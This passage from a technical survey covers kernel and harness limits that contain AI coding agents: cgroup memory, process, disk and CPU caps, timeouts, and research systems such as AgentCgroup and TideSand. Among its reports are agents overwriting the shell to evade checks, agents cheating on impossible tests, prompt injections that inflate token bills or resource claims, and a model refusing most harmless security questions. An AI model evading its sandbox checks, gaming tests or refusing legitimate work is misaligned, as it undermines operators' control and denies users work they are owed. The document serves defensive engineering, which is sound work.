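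**Processes.** A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself. An agent can write one by accident, for instance with a script that calls itself in the background. Heo gives fork bombs as the reason for a separate process limit, because they are likely to use up the machine's process IDs before they reach a memory limit.

If every copy of a program starts one more copy in each round, the number of processes doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 and reaches 128 after seven rounds. Under a `pids.max` of 200, the first 72 of the 128 attempts in the eighth round succeed, and the remaining 56 fail with an error. The kernel doesn't kill any processes, so all 200 remain, possibly retrying in a loop. With `cpu.max` set to half a core, they can use only that much processor time in total, and the rest of the machine keeps running.

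Killing the processes in a cgroup one at a time may not work, because a surviving process can immediately start a replacement for each one killed. Writing 1 to the file `cgroup.kill` makes the kernel kill every process in the group, including any created during the kill. To inspect the processes first, a supervisor can write 1 to `cgroup.freeze`, which pauses them all without killing them.

The process limit caps how many processes can exist at once, not how many a program creates over its life. It also counts threads, which are separate strands of execution within a process. Twelve test workers with 20 threads each count as 240 towards the limit, so a limit of 200 would break an ordinary test run.

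A program can fill a disk or slow it down for everyone else. `io.max` limits the slowdown by capping the bytes or operations per second that a group may read from or write to a device, and the kernel delays requests above the cap. `io.max` doesn't limit the total amount written, so a script capped at 10 MB per second can still write 36 GB in an hour.

Even the cap on disk speed depends on the file system. Most writes go to memory first, and the kernel copies them to disk later. The kernel can count these delayed writes against the group that made them only if the file system supports it. Heo lists ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs as supported. On any other file system, the kernel attributes them to the root of the cgroup tree, so the group's own cap doesn't limit them.

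A disk quota, which is enforced by the file system rather than by cgroups, limits the total space used by a user, a group of users or, on some file systems, a directory tree. A write that would exceed the quota fails with an error. A quota can also limit the number of files, which matters because a million tiny files can bring a file system to its maximum number of files while plenty of space is still free. A simpler alternative is to give each sandbox a file system of fixed size. RLIMIT_FSIZE cannot replace either method, because it limits only the size of each file and a program can still fill the disk with many smaller ones.

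### Counters as warning signs

The kernel also reports memory use and limit events in files that a monitor can read without stopping the group's processes. `memory.peak` holds the group's highest recorded memory use. `memory.events` records how often the group exceeded `memory.high`, how often it was about to exceed `memory.max`, and how many of its processes the OOM killer has killed. `pids.events` records how often the group hit its process limit. The kernel sends a notification when either events file changes, so a monitor doesn't have to keep checking them.

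These counts also help the agent. When the kernel kills a process for using too much memory, the only output may be the word "Killed", and the model may look for a bug that doesn't exist. A harness that compares `memory.events` before and after the command can report the actual cause.

For processor time, `cpu.stat` shows how many periods have passed and in how many the kernel throttled the group. The kernel would have throttled the 10-second program above in nearly all of its 200 periods. That figure shows that the program could have used more processor time than it was allowed, but an endless loop and a long compilation produce the same figure.

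Raw memory use is a poor sign of trouble. Heo gives the example of a program that saves network data to a file. It fills all available memory with cached data but would run just as well with very little. A better measure is how much time programs lose because a resource is short. Linux has tracked this since 2018 as pressure stall information, which Weiner describes in *PSI* (2018).

The kernel reports two percentages each for memory and disk. "Some" is the share of time in which at least one task was waiting for the resource. "Full" is the share in which every task with work to do was waiting, so nothing productive happened. If one of ten busy workers waits for memory for two seconds of a ten-second period, "some" is 20% and "full" is zero. If all ten wait for those two seconds, both are 20%. The kernel averages the figures over 10, 60 and 300 seconds, for the whole machine and for each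 cgroup.

A monitor can also have the kernel wake it when memory shortage has delayed tasks for a set time within a window of at least half a second, for example 150 milliseconds within one second. The monitor might then pause the group, raise its limit or kill it. Unlike a hard limit, pressure gives some warning before the failure, but a program that fills its memory in a fraction of a second fails before the monitor can respond.

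### Relying on the model to refuse

Kernel limits would matter less if models declined to write code that exhausts a machine. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how models respond to requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes. Its 500 prompts covered five categories, including escaping from the container, gaining administrator rights and attacking other systems, but none of the categories was resource exhaustion. Models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests. Another model judged the answers by reading the code, and nobody ran it.

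Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, filled that gap and did run the code. The benchmark has 1,260 prompts aimed at processor time, memory or disk. Sixty are direct, such as an instruction to encode and decode an array over and over until an interval of 90 to 150 seconds has passed. The other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 innocent-sounding introductions, one of which explains that the user is tuning an automatic scaling system and needs some load. Chua put them to seven commercial models, and GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into six outcomes. The three most relevant were:

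| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model asked a question, proposed something safer or wrote code that did not complete the task. o4-mini refused most often and also completed the most tasks.

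These results are for models that are now well out of date, and even as history they need some care. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, so completing a task did not crash anything. Many of the requests were also reasonable for a paying user to make, and refusing them would have been a mistake. The timeouts partly reflect the providers' settings, since Google stopped code after 30 seconds. The paper also gives its own cut-off as five minutes in one place and three in another.

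There is little evidence for Chua's conclusion that innocent wording weakens models' defences. Models refused so rarely that there was little defence to weaken, and the comparison the paper spells out, which appears to cover only Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives mixed results. That model completed 25% of the direct tasks and 16% of the disguised ones, but timed out on 6.7% of the direct tasks and 29.3% of the disguised ones.

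Subtracting these figures from the earlier ones would not show a trend either. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, including both of these, and found that refusal rates from different sets measure different things. It also found that none of the sets came with a standard statistic for agreement among its judges on what counts as a refusal.

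The more recent *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents waste resources without being asked to. The agents did routine tasks, such as completing a function, moving a file or running a test. A model then read the logs and flagged endless loops, oversized files and failed commands repeated without progress. The highest rate was 35%, for GPT-5 writing code in the Agno harness. On the same kind of task, GPT-5's rate was 5% in the OpenHands harness and 1% in smolagents, so the software around the model made a large difference. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 0% when writing code to 19% when running or testing it.

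The labels are uncertain. On a sample of 200 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time. However, a judge that never flagged anything would also score well when most runs are clean. Another candidate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the annotators only 48% of the time.

Do and colleagues also added rules to the prompt telling agents to inspect files first and stay within the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of resource exhaustion rose from 6.9% to 7.8% in smolagents and fell from 14.4% to 12.6% in OpenHands. The rules were general, so a specific warning about loops and large files might work better. But an agent that writes an endless loop by mistake has received no harmful request to refuse.

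Training a model to refuse can also make it reject harmless requests. One model that Bhatt and colleagues tested refused 70% of a separate set of harmless security questions that sounded suspicious. They recommend such training only as an extra layer on top of a hardened sandbox. The case for relying on the kernel is even stronger for resource exhaustion, because `memory.max` applies in the same way to an attack, a mistake and a legitimate job that is too big.

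### What these limits do not count

Kernel limits cover only what a group uses on its own machine. A request to a remote service takes almost no local memory or processor time, however much work it causes there, so a script that deletes a remote database with one short request stays far below every limit described here. The kernel counts the memory that network buffers occupy, but none of these limits restricts how much data a program sends or where. `cpu.max` also does not cover work done on graphics processors, so it would not have capped the cryptocurrency mining in the ROME incident.

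Paid calls to language models are a particular problem for agents. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that run up the bill by making an agent use more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's output can make it very long, or return errors that lead the agent to keep retrying. Long outputs are expensive because they usually stay in the conversation, which the agent resends with every call. An output of 20,000 tokens that stays for 30 more calls adds 600,000 tokens of input. The agent may still finish its task, so the waste can go unnoticed until the bill arrives.

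Their defence is a gateway outside the agent that all model and tool calls must pass through. Before each model call, the gateway calculates the call's maximum cost from the length of the input and the maximum length of the reply, and reserves that amount from the budget. After the call, it replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost. Since the actual cost can't exceed the reservation, the total can't exceed the budget. Retrying a step or making a new plan doesn't renew the budget, and recovery from failures has a separate budget that is never refilled. The guarantee holds only if the gateway keeps the credentials for the model service, because an agent with its own key could make calls that the gateway doesn't count.

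A script can also cause work on the same machine that the kernel does not count against the script's group. A new process starts in its parent's group, but a service that was already running belongs to its own. If a script sends a heavy query to a local database, the kernel counts the work against the database server. The same happens when a script starts a program through a job scheduler or a container manager, because the new process is the service's child, not the script's. Similarly, the kernel counts memory shared by several groups against whichever group used it first.

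The kernel can prevent a process from moving itself to another group. An ordinary user can move a process only with write permission on the nearest group above both the old and new groups, and a sensible configuration withholds that permission. This check doesn't cover work that a service does for the agent, so the operator has to limit the service itself or keep the agent from reaching it.

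## Setting limits when an agent's demand comes in bursts

Measurements of coding agents suggest that no single memory limit works well. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on 111 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. They ran all the tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 as well. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the researchers recorded its memory and processor use every second.

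### What the measurements found

For most of a run, the container used about 185 MB of memory, mainly for the harness. When a tool call ran tests or installed packages, memory use typically jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. The most extreme case was a task on the medical imaging library pydicom, where memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a machine that hosts many agents runs short of memory before processor capacity. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different harness in more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform.

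The size of a burst is hard to predict. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and depended on what the command did. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the 95th percentile for test runs with Haiku was an increase of 518 MB. Peak memory had almost no correlation with the amount of text the model wrote. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

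Agents also rerun the same commands. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever an agent made three or more shell calls in a row with the same test command. They found at least one in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, and the longest loop had 56 repeats. Most of this repetition is ordinary debugging, in which the agent runs a test, edits the code and runs the test again. A monitor that treated the third repeat as a fault would therefore flag nearly every run.

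Memory can build up over these loops by as much as 502 MB, so a limit that is high enough for the first test run may be too low for the fifth. Some of the build-up may be cached file contents, which the kernel can drop.

### The trouble with one fixed limit

If an operator sets the pydicom container's limit at its peak of 4,060 MB and reserves that much memory for it, the container uses 6.5% of the reservation on average, and a machine with 128 GB has room for only 31 such containers. If the operator sets the limit at the average of 264 MB instead, the kernel kills the test run at the first burst. In these experiments the harness ran inside the container, so a kill could also destroy the agent's conversation and several minutes of work. A restarted agent might take a different route and not reach the same solution.

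Applying the softer limit, `memory.high`, to the whole container doesn't solve the problem, because the kernel then slows the harness along with the tests.

The waste in this example comes from the reservation, however, because `memory.max` sets no memory aside. An operator can give every container a high limit and admit more containers than would fit if they all peaked together, a practice known as overcommitting. Take 200 containers like the pydicom one:

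- 200 × 185 MB = 37 GB for the baselines, which leaves 91 GB
- 91 GB ÷ 3.9 GB per burst = 23 bursts at once
- Peaks occupy less than 2% of the time, so about 4 containers burst at once on average

If the bursts were independent, 24 simultaneous bursts would almost never happen, but agents often start together. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a typical job on the platform DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents creates thousands of sandboxes within a short window. DeepSeek still overcommits, because about 90% of its sandboxes average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

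Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives separate evidence that tight limits can make tasks fail. Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. When the platform killed any container that exceeded the recommendation, 5.8% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no cap.

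Agents solved about the same share of tasks under the strict setting as under the threefold one, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Above the threefold setting, the share solved rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. The error rate therefore overstates how much useful work tight limits destroyed, but those limits also ruled out some approaches that would have succeeded.

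Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of resources and the kill threshold separately. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. This works for a fixed set of tasks, but not for an agent that receives new work every day, because its tasks can't be run in advance.

### Why a controller outside the kernel can be too slow

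An ordinary program could wait for the kernel's memory-pressure signal and then raise the container's limit. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this takes at least tens of milliseconds. They measured memory use growing by up to 3 GB per second, a rate that adds 150 MB in 50 milliseconds.

They conclude that by then the burst will have passed or the kernel will have intervened. Their own figures don't support the idea that the burst will have passed, since it lasts one or two seconds. Kernel intervention is a real danger, partly because the pressure signal is delayed. If the kernel sends the signal after programs have lost 150 milliseconds waiting for memory, and the controller needs another 50, memory use could grow by as much as 600 MB before the controller responds. Stalled programs grow more slowly than that, but a container near its limit may have less than 100 MB to spare.

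Such fast growth is rare. Memory use changed by more than 100 MB in only 1.7% to 3.8% of the one-second intervals. A controller outside the kernel would usually be fast enough, but it would be too slow at some moments when a kill is likely.

### How AgentCgroup works

AgentCgroup, the controller that Zheng and colleagues built, sets limits for each tool call and makes the fastest decisions inside the kernel:

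1. A wrapper around the shell creates a child cgroup for each command, inside the agent's own group, and moves the command into it. The harness stays outside the child group, so a limit on a test run doesn't slow the harness. When the command exits, the wrapper records its peak memory and running time and removes the child group.
2. Before the call, the agent may declare how much memory it expects to need, for example "high" for a test suite or "low" for reading a file. The wrapper converts this into a `memory.high` value for the child group.
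3. If the command exceeds its limit, an eBPF program delays its further requests for memory. The program runs at the point where the kernel counts memory, so it can react within microseconds. It slows low-priority work to protect high-priority work.
4. If delays aren't enough, AgentCgroup freezes the child group. Killing is the last resort and ends only the tool call, so the agent survives.
5. If the kernel kills the command, or the delays become hopeless, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output. The message gives the peak memory and suggests a smaller job, so the agent might run one test file instead of the whole suite.

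Throttling works well when another program will soon release memory, which is likely if bursts last a second or two. Freezing stops a program from growing, but the program keeps the memory it already holds. When DeepSeek's platform suspends a training job, it deals with this by freezing the job's containers and moving much of their memory to disk. It starts reading the memory back before it lets the containers continue. If a program needs more memory than the machine can ever supply, neither throttling nor freezing helps, and the program has to be killed. The message to the agent then matters most.

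In a small evaluation of AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues replayed the memory use of three recorded runs, one with high priority and two with low, at 50 times the original speed. Together the runs needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks. With 1,100 MB available and no controller, the kernel killed one low-priority run. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In a separate test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority run's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

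The rise from 66% to 100% comes from saving one process in one scenario. The replayed peaks were also about a tenth of the pydicom peak. Replaying at 50 times the speed makes memory grow faster, which is a harder test of reaction time, but it also means a delayed program waits only milliseconds for its neighbour's burst to end. Because no model was running, the experiment couldn't test whether agents declare their needs sensibly or respond well to the messages.

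AgentCgroup also depends on changes that the standard Linux kernel lacked. Zhu posted a seventh version of them in May 2026 in the patch series *mm* (short for memory management), still as a request for comments. The kernel developer Michal Hocko asked why a program couldn't achieve the same effect by adjusting the existing settings. Zhu answered that cluster managers often control those settings, and that brief corrections should work on top of the settings without changing them. According to LWN's *Controlling memory-management with BPF* (2026), the kernel's maintainers had merged none of the many similar proposals that had appeared by then.

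### Delaying the call instead of slowing it

Throttling keeps a program running but slows it down, which can mislead an agent that is measuring speed. An agent that tests two versions of an algorithm may choose the worse one because another program on the same machine was busy while it tested the better one. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by delaying a tool call until the machine has room for it, then letting it run at full speed.

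All of the agent's requests to its model pass through a proxy. When a reply contains a shell command, the proxy holds back that part of the reply until enough resources are free. To the agent, this looks the same as a slow model. TideSand predicts the command's processor use from the highest peak among the sandbox's last three heavy calls. It reserves that amount, or the sandbox's full limit if the prediction is at least half of it. The command may start if

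measured use + recent reservations not yet in use + new reservation ≤ 70% of the machine's cores

In the evaluation, the sandboxes shared 56 cores, so the threshold was 39.2 cores. Suppose sandboxes are using 30 cores, and commands that started in the last few seconds should soon take 4 more. A command with a reservation of 3 cores would bring the total to 37, so it starts at once, while one with a reservation of 8 would bring it to 42 and has to wait. TideSand applies a similar test to memory traffic.

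When memory use passes 90% and a sandbox is waiting for its model, TideSand moves that sandbox's memory to disk and brings it back before the next command. To guard against wrong predictions, TideSand also saves the complete state of some sandboxes before heavy commands. If the machine is overloaded for three seconds, it returns some of them to the saved state and runs their commands again later. It needed to roll back fewer than 0.5% of calls. TideSand can save a sandbox's state with Claude Code running inside it, although Zheng and colleagues had argued that an agent's state couldn't be saved this way. Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo messages already sent to other machines, so a repeated command may send the same message twice.

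Li and colleagues recorded runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then replayed the models' replies while running the tool calls for real. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserves each sandbox's full allocation. They measured accuracy as the share of calls that took less than 10% longer than on an uncrowded machine. They also scored identical solutions under different systems on AlgoTune, where agents earn points for making programs faster. Plain overcommitting changed the scores by 77% on average (standard deviation 278%), compared with 4% (standard deviation 14%) for TideSand.

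AgentCgroup's controller was one of the baselines and did little better than plain overcommitting. Between 52% and 84% of its calls met the accuracy standard, which was 9% to 42% below TideSand's results. But Li and colleagues tested an adapted version that ran in an ordinary background program with the standard cgroup settings. It controlled whole sandboxes because it couldn't create a child group for each call, and it inferred each command's needs from the command instead of having the agent declare them. The result is a reason to be cautious about throttling work that needs accurate timing, but it provides little evidence about AgentCgroup's in-kernel version or about work where a correct answer matters more than a fast one.

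### Using an agent's declared need safely

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that agents should reason about a resource budget and adapt before they exhaust it, because a conventional limit only kills the process that exceeds it. This approach depends on the agent's cooperation, which a monitor can't rely on. A prompt injection could make an agent declare a high resource need for every command. Even without an injection, an agent might gradually start doing the same, since each message about a memory shortage gives it a reason to ask for more.

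A limit on the agent as a whole contains most of this risk. If the agent's group may use 4 GB, declaring "high" for every command doesn't raise that total, so a false declaration takes memory only from the agent's other commands. But if the declaration also affects priority, it can take resources from other sandboxes. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, commands in the "high" class received more processor time and more memory protection than other sandboxes' commands. If agents could choose their own class under such a scheme, they would benefit from exaggerating their needs.

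The agent must also be unable to change the overall limit. DeepSeek reports that agents in its sandboxes tried to overwrite the shell program to get around checks. AgentCgroup's per-command limits depend on a wrapper around the shell, so if generated code can alter that wrapper, only the limit the operator set from outside still applies.

The harness can also check declarations against the peak memory that the wrapper records. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tests a comparable check on what commands do. Its harness makes an agent declare the type of each shell command and the reason for running it, then compares the declared type with the files that changed. In 49 runs where agents cheated on impossible tests, the comparison contradicted the declared type in only 3, while the agents' stated reasons revealed the cheating in 44. One reason for the few contradictions was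 that many of the cheats used file-editing tools, for which the harness assigned the type itself.

A declared memory need is easier to check because the recorded peak is a single number. Memory use varies so much that a mismatch isn't proof of bad faith. A match shows only that the forecast was accurate, which doesn't rule out misuse, since a cryptocurrency miner's resource use is very easy to forecast.

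### Heavy work and abuse

Kernel counters can't distinguish a miner from a long compilation, and process names are unreliable too. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found mining code in 43 AI applications on public hosting platforms, some of it running under the names of ordinary programs.

Waste also occurs without bad intent. One agent on DeepSeek's platform ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line until something stops it, and the platform's recording of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents responding to routine requests readily started background processes with no stopping condition. TideSand's proxy can't delay such a process once it is running, because the process doesn't wait for the model.

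The timing of a memory burst can help identify processes worth inspecting, but it is a poor reason to kill one. With Haiku, 98.5% of bursts above 300 MB occurred during tool calls, although those calls took up only 28.5% of the time, so heavy memory use after every command has returned would stand out. With GLM, only 67.3% of bursts occurred during tool calls, so a monitor that flagged every burst outside a tool call would have flagged about a third of that model's bursts.

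A budget for total processor time catches steady use that stays below every other limit. The Haiku runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average at 13.2% of one core, or roughly 46 seconds of processor time. A budget of eight minutes would be about ten times that average, and a miner using a full core would exhaust it in eight minutes. A long, legitimate compilation would exhaust it too, so freezing the group for inspection at that point is better than killing it.

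## Timeouts and step budgets

A processor-time budget would stop a cryptocurrency miner, but it might never stop a script that is waiting for a reply from a dead server. The script uses almost no processor time and can hold up an agent for days. To stop it, the harness has to limit elapsed time.

### Real time, processor time and silence

A real-time limit measures elapsed time from the moment the command starts, so it stops a script that is waiting for a dead server. It is a poor limit on computation because a program running on many processor cores can do a lot of work in a short time. On a 64-core machine, a program that keeps every core busy for nine minutes uses 9.6 hours of processor time without reaching a ten-minute limit.

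A processor-time limit counts only the time processors spend running the program. With a budget of one hour, it would stop the same program after about 56 seconds. The total in `cpu.stat` is the figure to check, and it includes any groups below the command's own.

An inactivity limit restarts its timer whenever the program shows activity, usually by printing something. This suits jobs of unpredictable length, such as a large download with a progress bar. Claude Code applies one to the model's replies and, with some model providers, abandons a streamed reply after five minutes without data, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. But an inactivity limit never stops a program that prints forever, like the `yes` command that filled tens of gigabytes on DeepSeek's platform. It can also kill a working compiler that prints nothing for ten minutes.

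A harness can use all of these limits together and add a cap on output. Claude Code, for instance, kills any command that prints more than 5 GB.

### Stopping a command cleanly

On Linux, a supervisor stops a process by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to exit. A program can catch it and finish writing a file or remove a lock before exiting, but it can also ignore it. No program can catch SIGKILL, according to the manual page *timeout(1)*, so SIGKILL works on a program that ignores SIGTERM but gives it no chance to clean up. A well-designed supervisor sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period, and then sends SIGKILL to any process still running.

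The standard `timeout` command can do this for a single program:

```
timeout -k 10s 600s python build.py
```

The command `timeout -k 10 600` sends a program SIGTERM after 600 seconds and SIGKILL ten seconds later if it is still running. Without the `-k` option, a program that ignores SIGTERM can run past its limit. GNU's *timeout* documentation gives the example of one that runs for its full 20 seconds under a five-second limit. The command still returns exit code 124, which means "timed out", so an agent that saw only the exit code would think the program had stopped on time.

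Exit code 137 means the process was killed by SIGKILL. The supervisor or the kernel's out-of-memory killer may have sent it, and the counters in `memory.events` show which one did.

Child processes are harder to stop. If a test script starts a web server in the background and then hangs, and the supervisor kills only the script, the server keeps running and holds on to its memory and network port. The `timeout` command normally signals the program's process group, a set of processes that can receive a signal together, but server programs often leave that group when they start. With `--foreground`, `timeout` doesn't stop child processes at all.

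A process can't leave its cgroup without permission, so the supervisor should signal every process in the cgroup. This is the default in systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines. It sends SIGTERM to the whole group, waits, and then sends SIGKILL to any processes still running. *systemd.kill(5)* advises against killing only the main process, because the others keep running while the service counts as stopped.

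For the forced kill, the supervisor can write to `cgroup.kill`. Brauner, who added this file to the kernel, had to handle programs that start new processes during the kill. The kernel first marks the group as dying. When it finishes creating a process in a marked group, it immediately sends that process SIGKILL, before the process can run any of its own code.

The supervisor should then wait until the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` falls to 0, meaning no live process remains. If the supervisor reports success earlier, the agent may start a second server while the first still holds the port.

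Write access to `cgroup.kill` is dangerous because the kernel doesn't check whether the writer would normally have permission to signal the processes in the group. Generated code that could write to this file for the harness's group could kill the harness. Xie (2026), in *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, proposed adding a warning to the kernel's manual against giving write access to anyone outside the group's trust boundary.

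A clean stop doesn't undo the command's work. An installation that the supervisor kills halfway through may leave a broken package behind.

### Deriving a time limit

A short limit kills healthy programs, and a long one wastes time on programs that have hung. With a few assumptions, a short calculation gives the best compromise.

Let *p* be the probability that a command hangs. If it hangs, the agent waits until the limit *T*, at a cost of *c* per second. If it doesn't hang, its duration has probability density *f* and cumulative distribution *F*, so the chance that it needs longer than *T* is 1 − *F(T)*. Killing such a run costs *L*, which covers the lost work and the repair. The expected cost is

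C(T) = pcT + (1 − p)L(1 − F(T))

A longer limit raises the cost of waiting and lowers the cost of wrongful kills. The derivative is

C′(T) = pc − (1 − p)L f(T)

and it is zero where

f(T) = pc / ((1 − p)L)

A density that rises to a peak and then falls can take this value twice. The second derivative, −(1 − p)L f′(T), is positive only where *f* is falling, so the minimum is on the falling side. At that point, waiting one more second adds as much loss as it avoids by letting healthy runs finish.

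Take some assumed numbers, chosen for illustration rather than measured. A command hangs 2% of the time, waiting costs 1 per second, and a wrongful kill costs 300, as much as five minutes of waiting. Durations are exponential with a mean of 5 seconds, so f(t) = e^(−t/5)/5. Then

- e^(−T/5)/5 = 0.02 / (0.98 × 300) ≈ 0.000068
- T = 5 × ln(2,940) ≈ 40 seconds

The best limit is eight times the average duration. The expected costs around it are uneven:

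| Limit (seconds) | Cost of waiting on hangs | Cost of wrongful kills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

When the right limit is uncertain, it is better to set it too long than too short, because halving it from 40 seconds to 20 raises the cost more than sixfold, while tripling it to 120 raises the cost less than threefold.

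The formula leaves out the time that healthy runs take, but including it would change *T* by less than a tenth of a second here. *T* is more sensitive to the mean duration than to *p* or *L*. Multiplying *L* by ten adds about 12 seconds, whereas doubling the mean duration to 10 seconds raises *T* to 73 seconds.

The shape of the distribution also matters. With exponential durations, a healthy run that has already lasted 40 seconds needs 5 more on average, the same as when it started. The durations of real commands may well have heavier tails, with very long runs more common. For example, an installation that usually finds its packages in a cache will occasionally have to compile one from source.

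Suppose the density is f(t) = (2/5)(1 + t/5)^(−3), which also has a mean of 5 seconds. Half of all runs finish in about 2 seconds, but 1 in 81 lasts longer than 40 seconds, compared with about 1 in 3,000 under the previous density. A healthy run that has reached 40 seconds needs another 45 seconds on average. The same condition gives a limit of about 85 seconds, even though the typical run is shorter.

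To use this calculation, an operator should record durations separately for each kind of command, since a file listing and a test suite take very different amounts of time. The records also need to include runs that an earlier limit cut short. Leaving them out makes long runs seem rarer than they are, so the new limit comes out too low.

### What agent products do by default

Claude Code gives each shell command two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. When a command runs out of time, Claude Code usually moves it to the background and notifies the model, which can then do something else. If the command begins with `sleep`, Claude Code stops it instead.

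This arrangement separates how long the agent waits from how long the program may run. A short wait then does little harm, because a healthy program loses no work. The program still needs a time limit, but Anthropic sets one for background commands only in unattended sessions, such as automated builds, and not in local sessions that a person works in. In unattended sessions, a command that moves to the background can run for another 30 minutes, or 10 in some one-off runs. A command that the model starts in the background also gets 30 minutes by default, and the model can request up to two hours.

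Under these settings, a command that hangs in an unattended session can run for 40 minutes, 10 in the foreground and 30 in the background. Claude Code then sends the model the reason it stopped the command, and the model can restart the command with a longer limit.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a similar design in January 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Bash tool* (2026), a command moved to the background after 10 seconds, and the harness killed it after 30 minutes. The agent could set both values for each command.

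### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Time limits give inconsistent results. A program that finishes in 39 seconds on a quiet machine may take 45 on a busy one, so a 40-second limit kills it only on the busy machine. Limiting the number of instructions the program executes avoids this problem.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format for programs that run inside a host program. Wasmtime, which compiles and runs WebAssembly, can give a program a supply of "fuel" and insert instructions during compilation that count the fuel used. According to the documentation of Wasmex, a library built on Wasmtime, most WebAssembly instructions use one unit, but a few, such as those that only mark the start of a block or loop, use none.

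One of Wasmtime's own tests shows the arithmetic. A function sets a counter to 10 and runs a loop of five counted instructions ten times:

- 5 instructions × 10 passes = 50
- 2 instructions before the loop = 2
- 1 unit for entering the function = 1
- Total = 53 units

With 40 units of fuel, the function would run out during the eighth pass on every machine, however busy. The Wasmtime developer Alex Crichton explained in the discussion *Fuel and async execution* (Parsons, 2022) that the compiled code checks whether the fuel has run out at the start of each function and loop. Checking there is enough because a program can't run indefinitely without repeating a loop or calling more functions. The cut-off is repeatable as long as the program behaves the same way each time, which it might not if it reads the clock or the network.

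Keeping the count slows the program down. Wasmtime offers another mechanism, based on epochs, that slows it less. The host advances a shared epoch counter, perhaps every 100 milliseconds, and gives the program a deadline, such as 50 epochs from now. The program compares the counter with its deadline at function entries and at each jump back to the start of a loop, so in this example it stops after roughly five seconds.

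cfallin (2022), the developer who proposed epochs, measured them at about twice the speed of fuel on some programs. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10%. The drawback is that the ticks follow real time, so the same program may stop at different places in different runs, or finish in one run and not in another.

Wasmtime's developers are also working on a version that removes the comparison. The program reads from a particular page of memory at each check and ignores the result. To interrupt it, the host makes the page inaccessible, so the next read causes a fault that Wasmtime catches. On a benchmark based on the SpiderMonkey JavaScript engine, the overhead was 2.8%, compared with 14.4% for epochs.

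Neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a program that is waiting for the host. If WebAssembly code calls a host function that sleeps for an hour, no WebAssembly instructions run, so no check takes place. Wasmtime's documentation recommends making such calls cancellable, so that the host can end them with an ordinary timeout. A long memory copy can also overrun a time limit, because the program checks the epoch only once, before the copy begins. At worst, it could copy 128 GiB without interruption, so a strict time limit also requires a memory limit.

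Fuel works only for code that Wasmtime has compiled. It suits a tool that runs small generated functions, but an agent's shell usually starts ordinary programs, which Wasmtime doesn't control.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, needs cut-offs to fall at the same point on every computer. Many computers run the same transaction and must agree on its result, which they couldn't do if slower machines timed out and faster ones didn't. Each operation therefore uses a fixed or calculable amount of "gas", and the sender sets a gas limit in advance.

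Gas also reflects that some operations use far more of the network's resources than others. *Gas and fees*, Ethereum's own guide, gives the example of a program that puts the number 42 in temporary memory and in permanent storage. The transaction uses 21,000 units of gas before any code runs. Placing a value on the stack, where the program keeps its working values, uses 3 units, but writing to a new storage slot uses 22,100. The total is a little over 43,100, which is within the example's limit of 50,000. With a limit of 40,000, the program would run out of gas at the storage write.

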